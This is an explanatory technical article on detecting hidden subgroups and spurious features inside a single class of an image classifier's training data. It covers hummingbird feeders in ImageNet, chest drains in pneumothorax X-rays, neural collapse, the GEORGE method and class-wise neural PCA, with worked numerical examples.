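# Finding hidden subgroups within one class of an image classifier's training data

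## What is a hidden subgroup, and which parts of a classifier matter for finding it?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Researchers train it on images that people have already labelled. The images under one label form a class, and they are rarely all alike. A hidden subgroup is a set of images within one class that share a property the labels do not record.

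The "hummingbird" class in ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, contains a hidden subgroup. In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) found a bird feeder visible in 15% of the class's training images and part of a feeder in another 15%. A class has about 1,300 training images, so 15% is roughly 200 photographs. Each is labelled only "hummingbird", but a classifier can still learn to treat the feeder as a sign of the bird, and then label a feeder "hummingbird" even when there is no bird near it.

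### From an image to a score

A neural network computes its answer in layers. The first layer takes the pixel values as input, and each later layer takes the previous layer's output. Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and usually applies a simple non-linear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers a layer produces for an image are called the layer's activations. Training adjusts the weights so that the predicted labels match the given ones as closely as possible.

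The last step is simpler than the others. The layer just before it, the penultimate layer, turns an image x into a list of D numbers, written φ(x). In the ResNet50 network that Neuhaus and colleagues examined, D is 2,048. For every class k the network also stores D weights and one constant, the bias. The score of class k, its logit, is the weighted sum of the penultimate activations plus the bias:

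fₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) + bₖ

Here φⱼ(x) is the activation of neuron j, and wₖⱼ is the weight that class k gives to that neuron. Finally, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit.

Suppose a network has only two penultimate neurons, one that responds to hummingbird plumage and one that responds to feeders. Their weights for the class "hummingbird" are 1.5 and 1.0, and the class's bias is 0.2. A bird at a feeder produces activations of 2 and 3, so its logit is 3 + 3 + 0.2 = 6.2. A bird at a flower, with activations of 2 and 0, and an empty feeder, with activations of 0 and 3, both get a logit of 3.2, so the logit alone can't distinguish them.

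Neuhaus and colleagues point out that 1,000 classes have to share 2,048 neurons, and that an earlier study had marked some single neurons as a genuine feature of one class and a spurious feature of another. So in a real classifier, a subgroup is more likely to correspond to a direction, meaning a weighted combination of many neurons, than to one neuron that responds to feeders.

The penultimate layer matters because the logit is a linear function of its activations φ(x). If we write φ(x) as a sum of parts, the logit splits into the same parts, and each part has a definite share of the score. Activations from earlier layers may also separate the images well, but the later layers then mix the parts, which makes their shares harder to determine. The weights matter too, because a neuron that varies a great deal between hummingbird photographs has almost no effect on the class score if its weight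 is near zero. Class-wise neural PCA, the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, therefore works on the products wₖⱼ φⱼ(x) rather than on the activations alone.

### What counts as a hidden subgroup

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Hidden Stratification*, give a small formal model of the situation. A list Z of yes-or-no attributes describes each example, and the label Y depends on only some of them. Two images with the same Y and a different Z belong to different subclasses. If Z records species and breed while Y records only the species, then the breeds are the hidden subclasses of "dog". The model also requires the subclasses to be meaningful and not arbitrary sets of images. Formally, each combination of attributes has to produce its own Gaussian cloud of points in the space of underlying features. (Papers call the same thing a subpopulation, a subclass or a stratum, and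 "hidden stratification" is the usual name for the phenomenon in medical imaging.)

Researchers often use labelled subclasses as a stand-in for hidden subgroups, which have no labels to check a clustering against. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad classes, each made up of several ImageNet classes. They withheld the finer labels from the networks but could use them to check how well a clustering recovered the ImageNet classes.

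Hospital metadata such as age and sex can also be the wrong labels for finding subgroups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, searched a large set of chest X-rays and found subgroups that hardly lined up with sex, age or ethnicity. Accuracy was below 60% on some of these subgroups and near 90% on most. No group defined by the recorded attributes had accuracy that low. Part of the difference comes from the method, which sorts images partly by the classifier's own predictions and so is likely to find groups that the classifier treats differently. Still, *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also argues that clinically important failures in medical imaging do not always follow the metadata available to developers.

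A feature that appears in every image of a class does not define a subgroup. Nearly every hummingbird photograph shows a bird with a long bill. The bill may add a lot to the logit, but it does so across the class, so its effect is part of the class average. The same would be true of an irrelevant feature. If every photograph in the class had a blurred green background, comparing those photographs could not reveal that the classifier relies on it. Methods for finding subgroups use variation around the class average, so they cannot detect features that do not vary.

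It is hard to decide whether images that share only a style form a subgroup. A clustering may put all the grainy or overexposed photographs of a class together, and they do share an unlabelled property. But that property comes from the camera rather than the scene, and the same cluster would probably appear in every other class. For everyday photographs, it seems reasonable not to count this as a subgroup of hummingbirds. The standard is different in medicine. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) treats performance loss from signal-level characteristics, which no clinical log records, as a form of hidden stratification. It also notes that clustering a network's activations may not reveal this kind of variation, because training pushes networks to become insensitive to it. A workable rule is to set a style cluster aside unless the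 classifier performs differently on it.

### Legitimate, spurious and harmful

A hidden subgroup can be a legitimate part of its class. In *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016) found that the ImageNet class "bell pepper" contained clusters of red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups, on the plant or on a cutting board. The red peppers are a hidden subgroup, and a network has to accept them along with the other colours to recognise bell peppers.

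The feeder differs because it is not part of the bird. Neuhaus and colleagues concede that a spurious feature is difficult to define properly. Let Cₖ be the set of all images that contain an object of class k, and S the set of all images that contain some feature s. The feature is correlated with the class if it often occurs with the class object but also occurs without it, so that both Cₖ ∩ S and S \ Cₖ contain images. A correlated feature is spurious if the classifier uses it as evidence for the class. A spurious feature is harmful if it is enough to produce the prediction without the class object in the image.

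That last condition matters most. The colour red also occurs both with and without bell peppers, so it would pass the first test, but it is a problem only if the classifier labels a red ball as a pepper. A spurious feature is also not always harmful, since people too use context to become more confident about what they see.

Neuhaus and colleagues distinguish two forms of harm. In a "spurious class extension", the classifier predicts the class for images outside it, such as labeling an empty feeder as a hummingbird. This may not lower accuracy on the usual test set at all, because such images rarely occur there. A "spurious shared feature" appears in two classes but more often in one. For example, jets of water appear in photographs of both fireboats and fountains, but more often in those of fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

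### How an average conceals a subgroup

The best-known case comes from chest X-rays of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung with air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it by inserting a drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) studied a network trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewed its mistakes and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no drain. He then labelled every pneumothorax image in the test set as "drain" or "no drain".

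Drains were present in 80% of them. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.87 for pneumothorax as a whole, 0.94 for the images with drains and 0.77 for those without. The overall figure matched the published results for this kind of network and did not reveal the gap. The network did worse on the patients who most need a diagnosis, since those with drains are already being treated and an untreated pneumothorax can kill.

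If a model detects 95% of the cases in a subgroup that makes up 80% of a class, and only half of the rest, it still detects 86% overall. Training also favours the larger subgroup, because it minimises the average error, and getting a rare subclass right reduces that average only slightly. Sohoni and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier whose boundary gets most points right but misclassifies two small groups.

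Later work has found the drain effect in much newer models. Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, used a dataset with chest drains in 74% of the pneumothorax images and 11% of the others. They trained a single linear layer on the frozen activations of eight large pre-trained networks. For small pneumothoraces with a drain, most of the models did well, and the best found about 97% of cases. Without a drain, all eight did no better than guessing. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, compared six models trained on images together with text, and five of them performed better on images with drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, was no better than chance at detecting pneumothorax on the study's main test set, so its result is little evidence of robustness.

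True cases with and without a drain may differ in other ways, so a gap between their scores does not prove that the drain itself raises the score. Images without the disease provide better evidence. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026), images without pneumothorax received higher pneumothorax confidence if they showed a drain, though the average stayed below 0.25, compared with 0.35 to 0.41 for true cases. By the definitions above, this suggests that the drain is a spurious feature but does not show that it is a harmful one.

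The failure is not inevitable. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021) examined a commercial system on pneumothorax images grouped by the presence of a drain and other factors. Oakden-Rayner, Jones and colleagues reported an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and concluded that a comprehensively trained network can perform well across several clinically meaningful subgroups.

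### Two basic tools

The radiologist found the drains by eye. To avoid this manual work, researchers treat each image's activations as a point in D-dimensional space and look for structure among the points of one class.

Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the class average from every point and finds the direction along which the points have the greatest variance. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to those already found. These directions, called components, are the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, and the eigenvalues give the variance along each. Every image then equals the class average plus some amount of each component. If a share p of the images lies a distance d from the rest along some direction, that separation contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance. This is about 0.13d² for a subgroup of 15% and about 0.01d² for one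 of 1%, so rare subgroups tend to end up in late components, which few people examine. Sourget and colleagues plotted the first two components of one model's activations and saw no pattern by patient sex, yet a simple linear classifier predicted sex from the same activations with an AUC of 0.98.

Clustering sorts the points into groups. The most common method, k-means, starts with k provisional centres, assigns each point to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. Agglomerative clustering starts with each image as its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. Unlike PCA, which gives every image an amount of every component, both methods put each image in exactly one group, and someone has to choose the number of groups. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues ran k-means on the pneumothorax images, with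 k from 2 to 5, and compared a cluster with many errors to one with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same procedure did not separate any useful groups in a set of bone and joint X-rays. Clustering can also find unexpected groups. Sohoni and colleagues found that handwritten sevens with a bar through the middle often formed their own cluster. But Nguyen and Kornblith found that two training runs of the same network could group the individual images quite differently, even when both runs were equally good at recovering known subclasses.

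Both tools return only numbers, so someone has to interpret each component or cluster, usually by looking at the images that score highest on it and deciding what they have in common. The next step is to measure how much it adds to the class logit, and for which images. The interpretation then has to be tested on new images, which for the feeder means photographs with a feeder and no hummingbird.

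## Does a network trained only on class labels keep subgroups apart?

Every method that searches a layer's activations for subgroups works only if images from different subgroups produce different activations. Training on class labels does not guarantee this, because it only teaches the network to distinguish hummingbirds from other classes. A network could do that perfectly while turning every hummingbird photograph into the same 2,048 numbers, in which case neither PCA nor clustering could separate the subgroups.

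### Early observations

In *Understanding Intra-Class Knowledge Inside CNN*, Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2015) took an early ImageNet network and grouped the penultimate activations of images from a single class. The groups corresponded to what they called "styles", which differed in things like the object's scale, angle or colour. Angora cats split into three styles with different head colours. One class can hold several styles because the logits are linear in the penultimate activations. If two sets of activations lead to the same prediction, any weighted average of the two does as well. A class therefore occupies a region of activation space, and its images can lie far apart there without any change in the predicted label.

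*Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues, 2017) presents Blocks, a visual tool that displays such groups. The user picks a class and a layer. Blocks computes the correlation between the layer's responses to every pair of images in the class and puts the results in a matrix with one row and one column per image. It then reorders the rows and columns using spectral clustering, which groups items by the strength of the links between them, so that similar images are next to each other. Latent subclasses show up as blocks along the diagonal. In the class "mushroom", one block consisted of red mushrooms.

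Subclasses that activate different neurons can still get the same label, because the final layers are fully connected and the class score can draw on many neurons. However, the network still mislabels some subclasses. Alsallakh and colleagues found that the neuron most relevant to "strawberry" in one middle layer responded to red objects. Photographs of unripe strawberries did not activate it, and the network often misclassified them.

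Both studies are old, and their evidence for subgroups consists of example images. Neither measured how well the groups matched known subclasses. A reordering algorithm puts similar images side by side in any data, so a faint block is weak evidence of a subgroup.

### Why neural collapse seems to rule subgroups out

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho described a phenomenon that seems to contradict these observations. They called it neural collapse, and it occurs when training continues after the network already classifies every training image correctly. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) defines it by three conditions, for data with equally many images in each class:

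- The penultimate activations of every image equal the average of its class, so φ(x) = μₖ for every image x in class k.
- The class averages, measured from their common centre, all have the same length and the same angle to one another.
- The weights wₖ of each class point in the same direction as its average μₖ.

Only the first condition matters here. In the two-neuron example above, a bird at a feeder had a logit of 6.2 and a bird at a flower had a logit of 3.2. After a full collapse, both photographs would have the same activations and the same logit. The covariance matrix of the class would contain only zeros, so PCA would return no components.

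This happens in ordinary networks. *Position* (2025) gives the example of a ResNet18 whose activations converge to ten vectors, one for each class in CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs it was trained on. Using an earlier layer may not avoid the problem, since *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) cites studies that observed collapse in intermediate layers too.

Most of the theory behind neural collapse uses a simplified model in which training can set each image's activations freely, regardless of the image. In that model, collapse gives the lowest possible loss. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, object that the model leaves out the images. The model therefore can't be used to determine whether differences between images affect a real network's activations.

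Many networks may also never reach collapse. *Hypernym Bias* (2025) reports that collapse appears only when accuracy on a balanced training set reaches 100%, and *Neural Collapse by Design* notes that standard training does not enforce it in practice. A network that still misclassifies some of its training images should therefore keep some variation within its classes. Findings also differ on whether collapse extends to new images. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only on the training set and another that found it on test images as well.

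### What remains after the collapse

Researchers usually measure the first condition with a ratio:

NC₁ = (1/C) · Tr(Σ_W Σ_B⁺)

C is the number of classes, Σ_W is the average covariance of the activations within a class, and Σ_B is the covariance of the class averages. ⁺ denotes the pseudo-inverse, which is used when a matrix has no inverse, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. A value near zero means images of one class lie very close together compared with the distance between classes. They could still form separate groups at that small scale.

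To test this, Yang and colleagues merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs: airplane with dog, automobile with frog, bird with horse, cat with ship, and deer with truck. They called the result Coarse CIFAR-10 and trained a ResNet-18 on only the five merged labels. NC₁ fell towards zero as expected, so the five classes had collapsed by the usual measure. But the average squared distance between two airplanes was smaller than between an airplane and a dog. The researchers also plotted the activations of one merged class, and the two original classes formed separate clusters. These clusters were still there in the pair they checked after 1,000 passes through the training data.

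They then measured how much of the original labelling they could recover, with a procedure called cluster-and-linear-probe:

1. Take the last-layer activations of the training images in one merged class and reduce them to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Run k-means with k = 2 on these points, and repeat for each merged class. This gives ten reconstructed labels.
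3. Train a linear classifier to predict the reconstructed labels from the original activations, before the reduction to two dimensions.
4. Test this classifier on the original ten-class test set, trying every way of matching the reconstructed labels to the true ones and keeping the best.

Accuracy was over 93%, about what a ResNet-18 achieves when trained on all ten labels. A linear classifier trained on the true labels did about as well. Picking the best match in step 4 explains very little of this accuracy, because it would have stayed near 50% if k-means had split each pair at random.

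The design also makes recovery easy because the researchers knew that each class had exactly two subclasses of equal size, and because subclasses such as airplanes and dogs look very different. The difference between subclasses that survives training is small compared with the gaps between classes. PCA on a single class can still find it, because PCA picks out the largest variation within the class, however small, but a difference that small can't change the logit much.

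During training, the activations first formed ten clusters, which followed the original classes, and only later contracted into five. When the researchers did the reverse and split every CIFAR-10 class at random into two labels, the activations again moved towards ten clusters first, and the ten-class pattern was still faintly visible at the end. The content of the images shapes the activations early in training, and the labels have more influence later. This suggests that stopping training early keeps subgroups further apart.

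Similar subclasses were much harder to separate. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 official groups of related classes. In a ResNet-18 trained on the 20 group labels, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles, and crabs with lobsters. Bicycles and motorcycles were both separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When the researchers formed the 20 groups at random, the classes within them separated much better.

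DenseNet-121 behaved like ResNet-18, but VGG, an older type of network, showed only the collapse, without separating the merged classes at any stage of training. Yang and colleagues could not explain why. They add that the learning rate and weight decay (a penalty on large weights) affect how clearly the subclasses separate.

### A proof for a simple case

Yang and colleagues also prove that a small network can keep subclasses apart. Their data come from four Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, two labelled +1 and two labelled −1. The clouds' centres are orthogonal vectors of equal length, and each cloud contributes the same number of points. The network has one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent, and its output is the sum of the hidden activations.

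Take two points x₁ and x₂ from the first cloud and a point x₃ from the second, which has the same label. Write h(x) for the hidden activations. The theorem states that after a certain number of training steps, with high probability,

‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖ ≪ ‖h(x₁) − h(x₃)‖

Two points from the same cloud end up much closer together than two points that share a label but come from different clouds. The proof shows that the weights line up more strongly with the centres of the clouds than with random noise in individual points.

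The theorem's assumptions are strict. The number of training points has to be much smaller than the cube root of d, the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 input values, so the theorem would cover only training sets of far fewer than 53 images. The proof also applies only while the inputs to the hidden neurons are still small, and does not extend to the long training that produces collapse. Finally, because the centres are at right angles, two clouds with the same label are no more alike than two clouds with different labels, which fits subgroups as different as airplanes and dogs much better than similar ones such as crabs and lobsters.

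### Subgroups with different error rates

*No Subclass Left Behind* (Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general argument for subgroups on which the classifier does badly. A prediction depends only on the activations, so if two subgroups had the same distribution of activations, the network would make the same share of errors on both. If it makes more errors on one of them, as with the X-rays with and without drains, their activations must differ to some degree, and a larger accuracy gap requires a larger difference.

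Their method, GEORGE, uses this to find subclasses and then improve performance on them. It first trains an ordinary classifier, collects the penultimate activations, and usually compresses them to two dimensions with UMAP, which has a similar purpose to t-SNE. It then models each class as a Gaussian mixture, a set of k bell-shaped clouds of points. It estimates each cloud's centre, shape and size, and assigns every image to the cloud that most probably produced it. GEORGE tries values of k from 2 to 10 and keeps the one with the best silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Because ordinary clustering often missed small groups, GEORGE also splits each cluster into five pieces and keeps a piece as a new cluster if it scores better than before and is not too small.

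Sohoni and colleagues tested GEORGE on four two-class problems with known subclasses. The classes in U-MNIST are handwritten digits below five and digits of five or more, with very few eights. In Waterbirds, they are land-birds and water-birds, and 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. In ISIC, they are benign and malignant skin lesions, and many of the benign images show a coloured patch. In CelebA, they are photographs of people who are blond and people who are not. The table gives the cluster that best matched each subclass. Precision is the share of the cluster that belongs to the subclass, and recall is the share of the subclass that the cluster contains.

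| Dataset | Subclass | Share of its class | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U-MNIST | Eights | 1.2% | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Waterbirds | Water-birds on land | 5% | 0.19 | 0.91 |
| Waterbirds | Land-birds on water | 5% | 0.33 | 0.93 |
| ISIC | Benign, no patch | 48% | 0.99 | 0.59 |
| ISIC | Benign, needed a biopsy | 23% | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| CelebA | Blond men | 6% | 0.14 | 0.88 |

The clusters met or exceeded these figures in every training run, except for the eights (80% of runs) and the biopsy cases (70%). The patch result is the clearest, even though its recall is only 0.59. Recall is low because the images without a patch often fell into several clusters, and merging those clusters raises it above 0.97. The researchers noticed the biopsy cluster without looking for it, and only then found in the records what its images had in common.

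The Waterbirds and CelebA rows are weaker evidence. Only one in five images in the first Waterbirds cluster was a water-bird on land. For these two datasets, GEORGE also reduced each image to one number instead of using UMAP. That number was the part of the image's activations at right angles to the classifier's decision boundary. The researchers acknowledge that this essentially picks out the images the network got wrong or nearly wrong. It can find a subgroup with many errors, but it gives little evidence about whether the layer separates subgroups in other directions.

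GEORGE then trains a new classifier to minimise the average loss on the worst cluster rather than on all images. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst subclass rose from 63.3% to 76.2%, while overall accuracy fell from 97.3% to 95.7%. Worst-subclass accuracy also rose on U-MNIST, from 93.9% to 95.7%, and on CelebA, from 40.3% to 53.7%. Training with the true subclass labels reached 89.3% on CelebA, so GEORGE missed most of the possible gain. On ISIC nothing improved, even though GEORGE had found the patch almost perfectly. The true labels didn't help there either, which suggests that those lesions are harder to classify. The gain from retraining is therefore a poor measure of how well the clusters match real subgroups.

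It is also unclear how much of the separation comes from the class labels, because three of the four networks, all but the digit network, started from weights already trained on ImageNet. Sohoni and colleagues also tried clustering the activations of BiT, a separate network trained on a very large image collection. On CelebA, this raised the precision for blond men from 0.14 to 0.93, and the worst-subclass accuracy after retraining reached 87.3%. But BiT did worse on the other three datasets, and the eights never formed their own cluster in its activations. The silhouette score did not help in choosing between the two networks, because it was lower for BiT even on CelebA, where BiT did better.

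### Natural classes and training choices

The subclasses in these tests often differ in an obvious way. Nguyen and Kornblith studied more natural classes using BREEDS, a set of benchmarks that groups ImageNet classes that look somewhat alike into broader classes. Each broader class in their experiments contained four ImageNet classes.

One measure of how well the clusters within a broad class matched its four subclasses was purity, the share of images that belong to the most common subclass in their cluster. For the penultimate layer of a VGG-16 network, the best clustering method reached a purity of 0.36 to 0.38 on three BREEDS datasets. With four equally common subclasses, purity can't fall below 0.25, and even random clusters would score somewhat higher. So this layer separated the subclasses only weakly.

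When the researchers assigned the same ImageNet classes to 13 broad classes at random, the clusters matched the subclasses much better, especially near the end of the network. They suggest that if the images in a class have little in common, the simplest solution for a network is to learn separate features for each subclass. With the random grouping, clusters from different training runs also agreed much better in the last layers. This grouping was a little harder to learn, and a ResNet-50's accuracy on the broad classes fell from 92.2% to 88.3%.

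These experiments also make the VGG result of Yang and colleagues look less general. Random grouping improved the clusters in VGG-16 as well, so VGG networks can keep unrelated subclasses apart in at least some settings. The clusters matched the subclasses best at the end of the network in ResNet-50, but in VGG-16 they matched best in the first of the three fully connected layers, just before the penultimate layer. Adding batch normalization, a step that rescales activations during training, moved the best layer of VGG-16 earlier but did not improve its best result.

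A vision transformer, a newer type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, produced weaker subclass clusters than ResNet-50. But the transformer also did worse on the broad classes (81.3% against 92.2%), so this result isn't enough to conclude that transformers in general separate subgroups poorly.

Nguyen and Kornblith used networks trained on either broad or fine labels to cluster four other image collections. Fine labels gave only slightly purer clusters, except on a collection of cat and dog breeds that shares 25 of its 37 classes with ImageNet. Networks trained with squared error loss instead of the usual cross-entropy had weaker subclass clusters in their last layers.

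### When a search is likely to succeed

Visual difference seems to matter most. A network is likely to separate photographs of hummingbirds at feeders from those of hummingbirds at flowers, because a feeder looks very different from a flower. Two similar species of hummingbird might overlap, as crabs and lobsters do. Most spurious features create subgroups that are easier to separate, since a drain or a feeder looks nothing like the object that defines the class. Subgroups are also more likely to stay apart when the classifier makes more errors on one of them, or when training stopped before the classes collapsed.

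A search can miss a subgroup even when the activations contain the information that separates it, because that information may not produce distinct clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained linear classifiers to predict the subclasses from each layer's activations. The classifiers' accuracy rose almost steadily towards the end of the network, while the quality of the clusters went up and down.

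PCA does not need distinct clusters to find subgroups. The linear classifier in the Coarse CIFAR-10 experiment shows that directions in the activations can separate subclasses. PCA can find such a direction if that direction accounts for enough of the variance within the class. This is easiest with the equal-sized pairs of subclasses in Coarse CIFAR-10, and harder with rarer subgroups.

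## How does class-wise neural PCA split a class into components?

Neuhaus and colleagues' class-wise neural PCA (NPCA) runs PCA on the weighted activations of one class. For any image, it then computes each component's exact contribution to the class logit.

### The derivation

Take a single class with weights w, bias b and n training images. The first step multiplies each penultimate activation by the weight that the class gives to that neuron:

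ψ(x) = w ⊙ φ(x)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, so ψⱼ(x) = wⱼ φⱼ(x). The logit is a weighted sum of the activations, which makes it a plain sum of the entries of ψ(x), plus the bias:

f(x) = Σⱼ ψⱼ(x) + b = ⟨1, ψ(x)⟩ + b

Angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bold "1" is a list of D ones, so ⟨1, ψ(x)⟩ is the sum of the entries of ψ(x).

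The second step computes the average of ψ over the training images of the class, and the third computes how the images vary around that average:

ψ̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ ψ(xᵢ)

C = Σᵢ (ψ(xᵢ) − ψ̄)(ψ(xᵢ) − ψ̄)ᵀ

C is the covariance matrix of the class. Its diagonal entries measure how much each weighted activation varies, and the other entries measure how strongly two of them vary together. (Covariance matrices usually include a factor of 1/n. Leaving it out rescales the eigenvalues and has no effect on the eigenvectors.)

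As in ordinary PCA, the components are the eigenvectors v₁, …, v_D of C, each scaled to length 1. The eigenvalue λₗ divided by n is the variance of the class along vₗ. Together the components express any image's deviation from the class average:

ψ(x) − ψ̄ = Σₗ ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩ vₗ

The inner product in this formula is the image's projection on component l, which is its distance from the class average in the direction vₗ.

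The last step adds up the entries on both sides. The left side becomes f(x) − b − ⟨1, ψ̄⟩. On the right, each component leaves a single number, the sum of the eigenvector's entries times the image's projection:

αₗ(x) = ⟨1, vₗ⟩ ⟨ψ(x) − ψ̄, vₗ⟩

Moving the constants to the other side gives the logit:

f(x) = Σₗ αₗ(x) + ⟨1, ψ̄⟩ + b

The last two terms are the same for every image and sum to the average logit of the class's training images. So αₗ(x) is how much component l raises or lowers the logit relative to that average. Because the shares add up exactly, we can also subtract one of them from the logit, as the correction method SpuFix does.

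If v is an eigenvector in PCA, so is −v, and software may return either. In ordinary PCA, it is therefore arbitrary which images get high values on a component and which get low ones. In NPCA, flipping the eigenvector changes the sign of both factors in α, so their product stays the same, and a positive α always means that the component raised the logit.

The identity also holds for new images, including images of other classes. But it would hold for any D perpendicular directions of length 1, even random ones, so it is no evidence that the components correspond to anything in the photographs. The components are linked to the class because the directions used are eigenvectors, the directions in which the class's training images vary most.

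### What the weighting changes

The logit would also split exactly without the weighting. PCA on the raw activations would give different directions uₗ, and the share of each would be ⟨w, uₗ⟩ ⟨φ(x) − φ̄, uₗ⟩. The weighting matters because it changes which directions PCA picks.

Suppose one neuron responds to feeders. Its activation is 4 for half of the images and 0 for the rest, and its weight is 1. Another neuron responds to bright photographs. Its activation is 20 for half of the images and 0 for the rest, and its weight is 0.01. Brightness is unrelated to feeders. The raw activations have a variance of 4 for feeders and 100 for brightness, so PCA would put brightness first, even though it can change the logit by only 0.2. After each activation is multiplied by its weight, the variances are 4 and 0.01, so PCA puts feeders first.

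The weighting also adapts the decomposition to each class. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) shows a neuron that probably responds to mountains, which is a genuine feature of "volcano" and "valley" but a spurious one of "ski", "marmot" and "alpine ibex". All these classes share the neuron's activation, but each has its own weight for it, so the neuron can contribute heavily to one class's components and very little to another's.

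Even after weighting, a component can have a large variance and no effect on the logit. The variance of αₗ over the training images is ⟨1, vₗ⟩² λₗ / n, which is zero if the entries of vₗ add up to zero. For example, if one neuron responds to birds facing left and another responds equally strongly to birds facing right, both with the same weight, NPCA would find a component that separates the two groups perfectly. Its entries would be about 0.71 and −0.71, so α would be zero for every image. This suits the search for spurious features, because the direction a bird faces doesn't change the score in this example. But sorting images by α, as Neuhaus and colleagues do, would not reveal the two subgroups.

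### An example with two neurons

Suppose a network has one neuron for birds and one for feeders. Their weights for "hummingbird" are 2 and 1, and the bias is 0. The class has four training images. Two show a bird without a feeder, with activations (2, 0), and two show a bird at a feeder, with activations (2, 4).

Multiplying by the weights gives (4, 0) for the first pair and (4, 4) for the second. The class average is (4, 2), so the constant is 4 + 2 + 0 = 6. Subtracting the average puts the images at (0, −2) and (0, 2). They vary only in the second entry, so the covariance matrix has 16 in the lower right corner and zeros elsewhere.

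Its eigenvectors are (0, 1), with eigenvalue 16, and (1, 0), with eigenvalue 0. The entries of each add up to 1, so the feeder component, (0, 1), contributes −2 to the images without a feeder and +2 to those with one. Using (0, −1) instead would give the same contributions, because its entries would add up to −1 and the projections would be +2 and −2.

| Image | Activations φ | Weighted ψ | Constant | Feeder component | Bird component | Logit |
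|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird, no feeder | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| Bird at a feeder | (2, 4) | (4, 4) | 6 | +2 | 0 | 8 |
| Feeder, no bird (new) | (0, 4) | (0, 4) | 6 | +2 | −4 | 4 |

The new image shows a feeder and no bird. Its logit is 6 + 2 − 4 = 4, the same as for an image of a bird without a feeder. If the other classes' logits are also the same for both images, the classifier gives them the same label, and the feeder would then be a harmful spurious feature.

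The bird's contribution is part of the constant. The bird appears in every training image, so it has no variance, and its component has an eigenvalue of zero. Anyone who looked only at components with nonzero variance would miss this component, even though it lowers the new image's logit by 4.

The constant also includes part of the feeder's effect. An image with neither a bird nor a feeder has a logit of 0, so the feeder adds 4. α is only +2 because the class average already includes half of that effect. If only 15% of the training images showed a feeder, the average feeder entry would be 0.6, and the feeder component would contribute +3.4 to images with a feeder and −0.6 to those without. So α for the same photograph depends on how common the property is in the class.

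*DiG-IN* (Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein, 2023) produced a similar effect with a component of a real classifier. It used an image generator to edit photographs of a fireboat and an alligator so that the first component of "great white shark" increased. The edits changed the water's surface and added no visible part of a shark, but the classifier labelled both images "great white shark".

### From 2,048 components to ten

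Neuhaus and colleagues applied NPCA to an adversarially robust ResNet50, a network trained to keep its prediction when someone changes the pixels slightly to fool it. The decomposition would work on any classifier with a linear last layer, but they needed a robust one for their visualizations, which are images generated to have a high α on one component. An ordinary network would have produced meaningless noise.

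Robustness lowers accuracy, and this network labels 57.4% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 81.2% for one of the ordinary ResNet50s in the same study. The lower accuracy may help NPCA, since a network that makes so many errors has probably not reached neural collapse.

NPCA produces one component per penultimate neuron, which makes 2,048 for each class. Many of them are of no use. PCA on n images gives at most n − 1 components with any variance, and a class has about 1,300 images, so around 750 components have none at all. The researchers also saw that the eigenvalues and the α values fell off quickly after the first components. They narrowed down the components of each class as follows:

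1. Keep the 128 components with the largest variance.
2. Generate a visualization for each of them.
3. Run each visualization through the network and record the probability it assigns to the class.
4. Keep the ten components whose visualizations get the highest probabilities.

Over 1,000 classes, this reduces about two million components to 10,000 for a person to inspect.

Step 4 selects for harmful features. Generating the visualization increases α for only one component, but the probability also depends on all the other components and on the logits of the other classes. If the image still gets a high probability, the property it shows may be enough to trigger the prediction. This selection makes the ten components a poor guide to a class's subgroups in general. For example, if a third of the images of some bird showed it on a twig, but the twig added only a little to the logit, the twig's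 component could have a large variance and still fail the last step.

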